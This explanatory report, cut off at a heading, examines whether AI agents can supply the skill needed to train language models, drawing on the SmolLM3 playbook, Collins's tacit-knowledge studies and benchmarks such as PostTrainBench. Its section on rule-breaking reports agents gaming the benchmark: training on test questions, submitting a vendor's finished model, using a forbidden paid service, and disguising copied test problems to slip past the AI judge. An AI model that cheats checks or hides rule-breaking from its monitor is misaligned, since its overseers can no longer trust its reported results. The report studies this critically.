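# AI coding and research assistants and the skill needed to train capable models

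## What training a language model takes beyond published instructions

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict text, usually from trillions of words. Companies and research groups train one by feeding text to a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, while an algorithm adjusts those numbers until the predictions improve. Researchers have described the general method in papers, free software carries it out, and several organisations release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But people who train models report that the work takes skill that nobody learns from the papers and software alone.

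AI assistants have begun to do much of this work. Some answer questions about code or research. Others, called agents, write training code, run experiments, read the results and try again on their own. If assistants can supply the skill that the papers leave out, more people can build capable models. It would then be harder to limit the spread of AI by relying on scarce know-how, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons.

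### The steps in making a model

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes in detail how engineers at Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, made SmolLM3. The model has 3 billion parameters, few enough for a phone, and was trained on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most technical reports present a finished training recipe, meaning the full set of choices behind a model. The engineers wrote the playbook to explain how they arrived at theirs, including their mistakes.

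A team first gathers web pages, computer code, mathematics and other text, filters it, and decides how much of each kind to use for training. Proportions published by other teams are hard to reuse. Hugging Face began its tests with code at a quarter of the mixture, as published research recommended, but scores on English tests dropped significantly, so it cut code to 10%. Research papers can make a small model worse because they are so specialised and their style is so narrow, even though they look like excellent training text. In earlier projects, the company had also tried software that chooses the proportions automatically, but it did no better than careful testing by hand.

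Teams test their choices on smaller models or in shorter runs, called ablations, because a full run costs too much to repeat. Hugging Face's standard ablation trained a model with 1 billion parameters for about a day and a half on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. The team ran more than a hundred ablations, which together with debugging used 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. A published recipe gives the choices that worked, but rarely explains which experiments were worth running or how far to trust a small one. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model will also hurt a large one, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Once tuned, two newer optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the parameters) beat the standard one at 1 billion parameters, but they became unstable more often at 3 billion. The team went back to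 the standard optimizer. It suspected that a bug of its own had caused the instability, but never confirmed this.

Pretraining comes next. In this first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from the whole corpus. For SmolLM3, this took 384 H100 chips and nearly a month. Published recipes give the least detail on what to do when a run goes wrong. Within hours of the start of the SmolLM3 run, training speed collapsed because the shared storage system was discarding data that the chips still needed. The engineers moved the data, but the speed still dipped. They eventually traced the dips to the program that feeds text to the model. It built an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so short tests had not revealed the fault. Its replacement read long files straight through, which made the loss (the measure of prediction error) jumpy, so the engineers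 had to shuffle the text.

The SmolLM3 engineers relaunched training, and for two days everything looked fine. After about a trillion tokens, the loss was still falling, but the model was scoring worse than its predecessor had at the same point, even though the predecessor had little more than half as many parameters. Of the few things the engineers had not tested separately, the most obvious possible cause was the code that splits a model across two chips when it is too large for one. Each piece should start from different random numbers, but the code had been giving both pieces the same ones. The fix took a few lines, but deciding whether to discard a trillion tokens of training was harder. The engineers discarded them because the model was on course to cost almost twice as much as its predecessor and perform about the same. With other faults, such as the sudden jumps in loss during the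 training of the open model Marin 32B, a team can often repair the run and continue.

Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant until post-training makes it usable. In post-training, a team usually fine-tunes the model on example conversations first. It may then adjust the model further with people's preferences between answers, or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Hugging Face says that choosing the examples "involves some taste and familiarity" with the available collections. For an earlier small model, its team chose a collection that looked excellent on paper, but the trained model answered "How are you?" with equations.

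Most descriptions of training put evaluation last, although every earlier choice depends on it. Loss alone can mislead. A model trained on Wikipedia gets a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because the next word is easier to guess, but it is not necessarily more capable. Models also struggle with lettered multiple-choice questions early in training, so at that stage Hugging Face compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer. A list of final benchmark results does not show which scores to trust at each stage. Scores also miss some problems. The engineers discovered by chatting with unfinished models that their code had deleted every system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) from the training data.

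Some of the decisions don't need to be exact. When the Chinese company DeepSeek varied the size of each adjustment to the model and the amount of text used to calculate it, it found a wide range of settings that worked nearly as well as the best. A newcomer can copy such numbers from a table. But Hugging Face lost a trillion tokens of training because of a random seed that nobody on its experienced team had thought to check.

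### Tacit knowledge and the laser builders

Philosophers and sociologists call skill of this sort tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, used the term for what people know but cannot put into words, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face among thousands, for example, but cannot say how. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is text, code or data that a stranger can follow. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) gave a working definition of tacit knowledge as whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or do not, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions.

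Collins's first case was the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the skill of building one reached seven laboratories in Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. One of the Canadians told him that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or someone had moved between the two laboratories. A single visit was often not enough, partly because the hosts did not fully understand why their lasers worked.

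In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021), Collins said one of the missing details was that the lead from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. Someone working from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to fire. Anyone who had seen a working laser knew to build a frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode. Written instructions could also lead people to attempt more precision than the laser needed. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and a British group found the job impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group built one with aluminium banister rail.

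Collins left open the possibility that someone could build the laser from written instructions alone. He mentioned a later article that included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and said that staff at an American laboratory who set out to follow it began by phoning its authors.

Collins later decided that he had been treating three kinds of knowledge as one. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book on the subject, he calls relational tacit knowledge "tacit for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because somebody is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear, and experts could write it down a piece at a time. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by taking part. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine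 can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. He sees no way, for now, of making collective knowledge explicit. All three kinds feel alike to the learner, because each seems to require time with somebody who knows. He now thinks that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge.

### Which kind model training needs

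Model training involves hardly any bodily skill. The work is recorded in code, settings, logs and scores, which a person or a program can read. Much of what the SmolLM3 engineers learned from their mistakes looks like what Collins calls relational knowledge. Once somebody has noticed that the two halves of a model must start from different random numbers, they can pass it on in a sentence. Trade secrets are also relational in Collins's scheme. Judging which experiments to spend the chips on, whether a model is pleasant to talk to, and when a result is good enough to stop probably still requires some collective knowledge, though it is hard to say how much.

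If most of the skill is relational, assistants are well placed to supply it, because they can draw on far more written material than any one person has read. Where nobody has written the answer down, an agent can sometimes find it by experiment, much as Hugging Face's engineers did, because a training run produces numerical results that software can use. Assistants might also help with what Collins called mismatched salience, in which the expert does not think to mention something and the learner does not know to ask. A manual is little help to a reader who does not know what to look up, but an agent with access to the logs might raise the matter without being asked.

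Much of the craft is already published. Hugging Face published the corrected lines of code for the random-number bug and its settings for each stage of training. It also advised readers to start from a design that already works, change one thing at a time, and make sure their tests reproduce other people's published scores before training anything. More of the craft is now built into software. Collins listed packaging as one way difficult procedures become routine, and the frameworks that divide training among many chips are packages of this kind. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Hugging Face started a project to build an open equivalent, BLOOM, and dozens of people worked on it for a year. By 2025 the company estimated that two or three people with enough chips could probably pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. The comparison is loose because the BLOOM group had to build its own software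 and corpus, while later teams could download theirs.

Those two or three would still have to be good, and Hugging Face believes teams get good by training models often. Its engineers had already done four projects and still found that every run went wrong in a new way. A written account of the last fault helps with the next one only if the reader can see how the two are similar.

### Where researchers spend their skill

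Before agents were much use, Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers how they spent their time. They considered planning and forming hypotheses vital, but their accounts suggested that coding and debugging took far more hours, even for senior people. All eight expected automation to matter most in engineering over the following five years. One added that help would be most useful with code that throws no error but gives wrong results, which is also the hardest kind to debug. The fault in SmolLM3 was almost exactly this kind of problem.

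Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown. (O*NET is the US government's database of occupations and their tasks.) Three researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, listed more than sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company and sorted them into six categories. Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives these as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Most of the trouble with SmolLM3's main run falls under Run, which includes watching training runs, catching and fixing problems in them, and keeping large clusters of chips working. The researchers divided tasks that call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, especially finely because people disagree about them.

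They also gave each task a mark from 0 to 5 for how far they thought current AI automates it:

| Mark | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of it |
| 1 | Occasional lookups or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task | Drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
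| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The researchers call the scores quite subjective. The scale is still useful because it separates how much of the work an AI does from whether the task needs a competent person. A task scored 4 still needs someone who can tell good work from bad, even though an AI does most of the work.

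Newer measurements suggest that progress across the tasks is uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studied the company's own use of coding agents. Citing that study, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Agents therefore already do fairly well at watching a run, where a beginner might seem most exposed, but this is a different task from deciding whether to abandon a trillion tokens of training.

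### The argument, and the two kinds of help

The case that assistants will let many more people build capable models needs four premises:

1. Training a capable model takes skill beyond what people can get from the published text and code.
2. Assistants can supply that skill.
3. They supply it to people who lack it, and not only to experts.
4. Nothing else, such as chips, data or money, then holds those people back.

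If any of these premises is false, the conclusion does not follow. SmolLM3 is decent evidence that the skill is real, at least for a small model in 2025, since a team with its own earlier recipe still had to start again. Skill is not the only requirement, as the project also used 437,760 chip-hours before post-training. Chips and skill can partly substitute for each other, because a person with poor judgement about which experiments to run will need to run more of them.

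It is harder to establish whether assistants supply the skill to people who lack it, because assistants can help in two ways that are easily confused. They can save labour, so that an expert does what used to take a team of experts, or replace skill, so that a non-expert does what used to take an expert. Most of the evidence is about labour saving. In a pilot study by the evaluation group METR, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used one of two AI models to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the older model's users achieved in eight. That is a large saving for people doing research, but the study doesn't show what someone with no background would have managed.

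Owen's interviews suggest that if coding and debugging fill most of a researcher's week, an assistant that takes them over frees most of that week but still leaves the researcher to decide what to try. One of the eight interviewees pointed out that when an agent tests a new architecture and reports a failure, the architecture may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake. An expert has some idea how to find out which, while a beginner may not realize that both are possible.

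To show that an assistant can replace skill, researchers have to measure uplift, the difference the assistant makes to what a person can achieve. They have to compare people who do not already know how to train models but have an assistant with similar people who have none. An agent that trains a good model by itself is also relevant, since in principle anyone could start it. But whoever set the task also chose the goal, the starting materials, the test and the time limit, and some of the skill may lie in those choices.

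## PostTrainBench: agents that fine-tune small models in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can post-train a language model without human help. Each agent was given a small base model, one H100 chip, ten hours and internet access, and told to get the highest score it could on a named test. It had no starter code, training data or recommended settings, so it had to find data online, write and run the training program, and hand over a finished model.

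### The design

The four base models are Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Google's Gemma-3-4B, and the base version of SmolLM3, the model in Hugging Face's playbook. An agent trains each model separately for each of seven tests, which makes 28 runs, and Rank and colleagues put the leading agents through the whole set three times. Each run is scored on only one test, so an agent training Gemma for school mathematics isn't penalized if Gemma gets worse at conversation.

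Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The scaffold affects scores a good deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in the company's own scaffold but 7.7% in an open-source one, which is barely better than not training.

The agent may look at the test questions and run the test on its model any number of times. It may not train on the questions or answers, change the scoring program, or submit anything except a model it trained from the assigned base. Afterwards, a second AI agent reads the code from the run and decides whether the first agent broke these rules. If it finds a violation, the run gets the score of the untrained base model.

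Post-training normally raises scores far more on some tests than on others. To keep the large gains from dominating the average, Rank and colleagues weight each test by 1 / (official score − untrained score), then scale the weights to add up to one. The official scores are those of the post-trained versions released by Alibaba, Google and Hugging Face. Closing the whole gap between the untrained and official models on any one test therefore adds about 6.2 points to the average. An agent that changed nothing would average 7.5%, and one that matched the official models on every test would average 51.1%.

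### The first results

In the first results, from March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%. This was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code. Its success varied widely from test to test:

| Test | Task | Untrained models | Models trained by Opus 4.6 | Official models | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Function calling | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
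| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| HealthBench (easy version) | Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
| Arena-Hard | Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |

Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. GPQA is multiple choice, and random guessing should score 25%. The untrained models did much worse because base models often fail to answer in the format the scoring program requires. Opus 4.6 raised their scores to about the level of guessing. By the weights above, that improvement accounts for almost a quarter of its total gain.

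Rank and colleagues also tested the base models without any training, but with a few worked examples before each question. The examples raised the average score from 7.5% to 18.1%. On both mathematics tests, coding and health advice, the untrained models with examples scored higher, sometimes only slightly, than the models Opus 4.6 had trained. The two are about level overall if function calling is left out, so most of the best agent's advantage over good prompting in March came from that one test.

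### Why function calling suits an agent

Function calling means turning a request, such as a question about the weather in Oslo, into an exact command that other software can run. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of this skill, while Google's post-trained version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3 to score 91%, compared with 84% for the official version.

Each question has only one right answer, down to the exact values in the command, so a program can mark it and the agent quickly finds out whether a change helped. Base models fail almost every question at first, probably because they have not learned the format. Fine-tuning on examples is a good way to teach a format, and anyone can download large collections of such examples. Creative writing has none of these advantages. A second AI model compares the writing with a small reference model's, and no agent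 scored much above 10% in March.

Google's engineers also had a harder job, because they were making a general assistant that has to chat, reason, write code and behave safely, while the agent could sacrifice all of that for one score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that developers can distort comparisons between models by training for the kind of task a test involves, even without using the test's questions. They do not regard this as malpractice. PostTrainBench agents train for the test by design, so the scores of 89% and 67% are weak evidence of whose engineering was better. The SmolLM3 result is harder to dismiss, because Hugging Face had trained that model to use tools.

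The 89% also needs caution because, in its twelve function-calling runs, the same agent trained three of the four base models on the test's own questions. The questions are in a public dataset under the label "train", and the agent often did not recognise them as the test. The judge presumably cleared the 89% run, since a breach would have lost it the score, but Rank and colleagues accept that the judge can be wrong. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists a newer agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 93.5% with SmolLM3, which makes it less likely that the finding rests on one doubtful run. Success is still not dependable, since Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored zero with the same base model.

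### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The agent listed seven tasks, checked the clock and the chip, and tried the untrained model on twenty of the test's problems, none of which it got right. The agent then searched the web for a collection of programming exercises and wrote a training script. It chose low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. It also wrote a filter to remove exercises that contained any of more than seventy signs of the test's problems, such as their function names.

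The agent's first training job, two passes through 203,178 examples, was far too big. After five hours and 43 minutes it was 38% done, with an estimated nine hours to go. It then hit a time limit and stopped, leaving the agent just under four hours. The progress display would have shown a similar estimate within the first few minutes, and an experienced engineer would probably have checked it. The agent cut the job to one pass through 20,000 examples, which finished.

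Then the scoring program could not load the model. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also handles images and that the program needed a settings file for them. It downloaded the file and ran the test, and the model scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained again on 30,000 examples, reached 37.3%, and copied the model into the submission folder. The run took nine hours and twenty minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model, plus up to about $30 for the chip. Google's official version scores 69.5% on the same test, according to *TrainExplorer*.

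Much of this is the kind of debugging that Owen's interviewees spent so many hours on, and the agent did it competently. The missing settings file could have held up a beginner for an afternoon. The agent's first job was too large, though, which is a mistake beginners make.

In the March runs, every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning with example answers and spent its effort on the data and settings. A later study of 1,338 agent runs examines this pattern in detail. Many agents stopped well before their ten hours were up, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically finished within two or three hours.

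### Rule-breaking and the July revision

Some agents raised their scores without training a better model. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, with a comment in its code that the purpose was to overfit. Kimi K2.5 failed several times to train a Qwen model and then submitted Alibaba's finished version. Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. About four and a half hours later, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could still see.

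Opus 4.6, the best agent, also broke the rules most often. The judge flagged it twelve times in 84 runs. In one case it had copied problems from the coding test and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. The judge never flagged Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second overall.

When the judge catches a breach, the run is scored as if the agent had done nothing, which lowers the agent's average. Eight of Opus 4.6's flags came from the coding test, which it attempted only twelve times. That probably explains much of the difference between its 24.7% on that test and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 40.2%. If Opus 4.6 had matched Gemini on coding, its overall score would have been about 1.6 points higher. Breaches that the judge misses raise an agent's average by an unknown amount.

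The PostTrainBench team released version 1.1 in July 2026 to harden the benchmark against this kind of cheating. In September, as part of version 1.2, it published rules for a judge that checks how agents use paid AI services. Cheating may be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report in December that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

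Scores have risen despite the stricter rules. The version of *PostTrainBench* at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, reported a best agent score of 27.9%. In November, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) listed official version 1.1 scores, the highest of which were 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Kimi K3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had scored 9.9%.

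Rank and colleagues had expected reaching around 30% to be relatively easy, because an agent can get that far by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers. They thought approaching 50% would probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's answers. The leading agents now score slightly above 30% overall, and well above it on some tests. With SmolLM3, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 75% on school mathematics, compared with 82% for the official model, and both Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 beat the official model on health advice. Results on competition mathematics and creative writing remain weak.

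### Teaching agents to train models

Two teams with some members in common, mostly based in China, have tried two ways of making agents better at this work. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) left the agent's underlying model unchanged and gave the agent structured tools and procedures for planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 12.1% to 19.6%.

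Gao and colleagues went further and trained the agents themselves. Their software turned published research papers and an existing collection of tests into 281 practice tasks, called RSI-Dojo, and they recorded strong models working on them. Even these models kept making a few simple mistakes. In a sample of 100 runs, 23 produced a model that did not stop properly at the end of an answer, because the agent had left one setting unchanged, and 22 used too little training data. After the researchers added written advice about such mistakes, the counts fell to 14 and 3 in another 100 runs. Knowing how to avoid these mistakes is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and writing it down helped, though less with the stopping problem.

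The researchers then discarded runs in which the agent made these mistakes, cheated or failed to improve the target model. They fine-tuned two open-weight Qwen models on the remaining 324 sessions. The larger one, with 35 billion parameters, improved from 13.1% to 30.0% on PostTrainBench, about level with GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in the same set-up. The number of pairings in which it completed at least one valid training job rose from 15 to all 28.

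So a few hundred good examples taught much of this skill to a model that anyone can download, and Gao and colleagues have published their data. But the trained agent could learn only what stronger agents had already managed to do. Their practice runs on difficult mathematics rarely produced any improvement, so few passed the filter, and the trained agent stayed weak on competition mathematics.

It also had help with data, because the researchers downloaded useful datasets in advance, including ones that other agents had used in published PostTrainBench runs. Choosing data is a large part of training a model well, and some of that work was done before the run started. The highest scorer in their comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 36.4%, trained the small model with a larger one as teacher in ten runs. The benchmark's rules allow this, but Gao and colleagues point out that this fairly simple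 strategy may raise scores.

### Reinforcement learning and embedding models

PostTrainBench agents can avoid methods that are hard to get working. In March, only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always after ordinary fine-tuning and with a simple check for right answers as the reward. Sonnet 4.6 tried it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Chen and colleagues introduced Agent² RL-Bench in 2026 to address this gap. Gao and colleagues describe it as a test of whether agents can design, write, debug and run a reinforcement learning pipeline within a fixed budget. This is a harder test of skill than fine-tuning because the agent has to build a loop in which the model produces answers, receives rewards and changes in response, and a badly chosen reward can teach the model the wrong thing while its scores rise.

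El Assadi, Chung and Shah (2026), in *AutoEmbed*, kept the single H100 and the ten hours but switched to embedding models. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search systems use these lists to find relevant documents. The researchers also split every test in half, giving the agent one half to work with and scoring its model on the other. This removes the advantage of tuning a model to the questions that decide its score.

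In one setting, the four agents started from a raw encoder, a model that reads text but has had no training as an embedding model. All of them raised its score from 38.0 to between 58.2 and 62.8, and the best came within 1.5 points of a published embedding model of the same size. They were still fourteen points behind the published model at retrieval, the task of finding the right document. In another setting, they started from an already strong embedding model, and none improved it meaningfully. When they adapted an embedding model to legal, financial, medical or code search, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 8.5 points.

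El Assadi and colleagues conclude that the room for improvement in the starting model mattered most. An agent can apply a known recipe to a model that hasn't been trained with it and get most of the benefit. Where experts have already applied the recipe, further gains depend on finding something they missed, which the agents did not do in ten hours. This limitation matters less to a newcomer trying to catch up than to a company trying to stay ahead.

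The fine-tuning method may also have mattered. Runs that adjusted all of a model's parameters gained 8.9 points on average, compared with 2.2 for runs that used low-rank adaptation. But the agents chose their own methods, so the difference may partly reflect the tasks they used each method for.

The audit found no run that had trained on a hidden question together with its matching document. But six submissions used prompts that depended on the name of the test task, and one of these had the same encoder the agent had started with. The audit could not settle whether this was legitimate adaptation or cheating, which El Assadi and colleagues say depends on what the test is meant to measure. A similar question arises in PostTrainBench. Studying a model's failures and finding data to fix them is good practice, and Gao and colleagues encourage their agents to do it. But when Opus 4.6 worked through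 individual test questions that its model had got wrong and generated training data to match, Rank and colleagues treated this as a form of contamination.

### How much of the skill came from the agents

The agents worked without human help during PostTrainBench runs. They found data, wrote working code, recovered from failures and produced better models, so they have some of the skill that post-training requires. But people had already set the goal and the test, installed mature training software and pretrained the base model. PreTrainBench tests pretraining separately.

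Epoch AI says the average score reflects broad post-training competence because it covers several models and tests. But no agent had to make one model that was good at all seven tests. A team building an assistant has to do that and also catch faults that no test measures, such as SmolLM3's missing system messages. An agent working towards a single score would have had little reason to look for such faults.

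The official models' average of 51.1% also doesn't show what an expert would get from one chip in ten hours, because companies typically spend thousands of chip-hours on post-training. Finding that out would require giving engineers the same task, and ideally beginners as well.

The agents also worked only with small models. The largest has 4 billion parameters and fits on one chip, so they never had to split a model across several chips, which is where SmolLM3's most expensive fault arose. Lambert (2026) says in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes. It now involves many rounds, in which the model produces new answers, another model or a program scores them, and training starts again. Even if an agent replaced all of the expertise, a newcomer would still have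 to pay for those rounds.

Someone with no background in training could probably already give an agent a small base model and a test for a narrow task, and get back a useful model for less than $50. They would still need a test that measured what they wanted, and some way to tell whether the agent had trained the model on the test's answers.

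## A study of 1,338 agent runs: good execution, fixed plans

A final PostTrainBench score cannot show whether an agent was right to stick with fine-tuning or had missed signs that it could bring no further gains. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 1,338 runs to find out.

The study distinguishes execution from strategy. Execution means carrying out a chosen training method by formatting data, tuning settings and fixing bugs. Strategy means choosing the method and changing it when the results are poor. A beginner whose agent executes well may still need to know when to switch methods.

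### The strategy gap and the execution gap

Lim and colleagues define a strategy as a combination of the training algorithm, the source of the data (collected from elsewhere, generated by the model itself, or both) and the training stages. Everything else counts as execution. For a run that keeps its first strategy throughout, they split the distance to the best possible score into two parts:

V* − V(τ) = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V(τ)]

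V(τ) is the best score the run reached, V*(s₁) is the best score anyone could reach with the run's first strategy, s₁, and V* is the best score anyone could reach with any strategy. The strategy gap is V* − V*(s₁), and the execution gap is V*(s₁) − V(τ).

Suppose fine-tuning can raise a small model's score on a test to at most 60, while reinforcement learning can raise it to 80. An agent that chooses fine-tuning and reaches 50 is 30 points short of the best possible score, with a strategy gap of 20 and an execution gap of 10. Tuning its data and settings can gain it only those 10 points. If it switches to reinforcement learning and does it badly, reaching 65, it still beats perfect fine-tuning. But if it switches with an hour left, it may end up with 45, which is worse than if it had continued fine-tuning.

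Researchers cannot measure either gap directly in a real run, because nobody knows the 60 or the 80. Lim and colleagues instead counted how often agents changed strategy, then tested what happened when someone made them change.

### How rarely the agents changed course

The records came from PostTrainBench's published runs and covered twenty combinations of scaffold and underlying model. The researchers counted a training job only if a command had started to change a model's parameters, and they found 5,111 such jobs in 900 of the runs. The agents prepared data, trained and tested models, and fixed faults. On every test, the submitted models scored higher on average than the base models. Lim and colleagues call the agents "reliable executors". That description seems generous, because they could identify no training job in about a third of the runs.

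The agents almost never changed strategy between consecutive training jobs, doing so in 74 of 3,557 pairs (2.1%). They changed the data source 38 times, the algorithm 35 times and the stages once. On competition mathematics, where scores stayed close to zero, even agents using the scaffold with the most changes switched strategy in only 10.6% of pairs.

The 2.1% depends partly on definitions. For example, swapping one public dataset for another counts as execution. The researchers could trace the data's origin for fewer than half of the relevant jobs, so they probably missed some changes. But where they could trace it, agents changed the source in fewer than 3% of pairs.

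The starting method depended more on the agent than on the task. Among runs where the researchers could identify the first strategy, Claude Code started with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, in 72%. Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold, started with low-rank adaptation or a similar method that trains only a small share of the parameters in 90%. Claude Code started with full fine-tuning more often than Codex CLI did in all 28 pairings of test and base model.

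Humans change direction more often than agents. *TraceML* (2026) compared how agents and humans develop machine learning programs, and counted an edit as a pivot if it changed the underlying model, data representation, objective or validation method. Humans pivoted in 25% of steps and Codex in 9%. These figures can't be compared with Lim and colleagues' 2.1%, which uses a different definition. Humans also went back to approaches they had dropped, which the agents almost never did. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes similar behaviour in two research projects, where agents reran experiments but never abandoned an approach and started again.

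Changing plans often is no better by itself; the skill is in judging when a change is worthwhile. MLEvolve, an automated system for developing machine learning programs, changed plans in 58% of steps, and the gains and losses that followed cancelled out. Switching also had mixed results in the PostTrainBench records. One agent raised Gemma's creative-writing score from about 8% to 16.7% by moving from fine-tuning to training on preferred and rejected answers. Another agent made the same switch with SmolLM3, and the model scored lower on the agent's own check of writing quality.

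### Giving the agent written experience

Lim and colleagues next investigated what the agents lacked, starting with experience. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to train Qwen3-1.7B for school mathematics, short Python functions and competition mathematics. They ran each set-up three times per test, giving each run ten hours on four Nvidia A800 chips.

The researchers gave the agent three aids. A journal stored the agent's plans, results and lessons so that the agent could find them again late in a run. A skill library held short files of advice condensed from 908 documents from open-source training projects. These documents were manuals, recipes and bug reports, about 937,000 words in total. An evaluator, a second copy of the agent, examined the trained model on request and suggested what to do next.

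The aids helped a lot. The table's last column shows what share of the gap between the untrained model and Alibaba's official version the agent closed across all three tests.

| Set-up | School mathematics | Python functions | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 alone | 64.7% | 32.0% | 48.6% |
| With all three aids | 77.3% | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Without the journal | 74.5% | 50.2% | 65.5% |
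| Without the skill library | 73.1% | 54.5% | 66.6% |
| Without the evaluator | 68.2% | 42.6% | 56.8% |

The agent consulted the skill library an average of 18 to 60 times per run, depending on the test. It could add advice to the library but never did.

The agent used the aids to improve its execution but did not change its strategy. Lim and colleagues sorted the evaluator's suggestions from one run of each test. The agent adopted all 22 suggestions about execution, such as changes to settings or output format, and none of the 21 about strategy. In the Python run, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 reviews, and in one review it told the agent to abandon fine-tuning because further rounds would help little. The agent noted in its journal that fine-tuning had plateaued. It wrote a program for reinforcement learning but never ran it, and trained 14 fine-tuned versions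 instead.

The 21 refusals include repeats, because the researchers counted the same advice each time the evaluator gave it. The agent may also have been right to refuse some of the advice. In the competition mathematics run, the agent was already using reinforcement learning, and the evaluator proposed three times that it add a short stage of fine-tuning first. In separate runs with the same base model, the agent checked whether such a stage was necessary and found that it was not.

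Lim and colleagues also compared scores with the number of tokens the agent had used, to see whether more reasoning would help. On school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token use, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On Python functions, scores rose 51.8 points in the first half and 9.8 in the second. On competition mathematics, the agent gained one more correct answer out of 30 after roughly 14 million extra tokens, which could easily be chance. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the amount of reasoning, because tokens accumulate as a run goes on and the easy improvements tend to come first.

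### Telling the agent to switch

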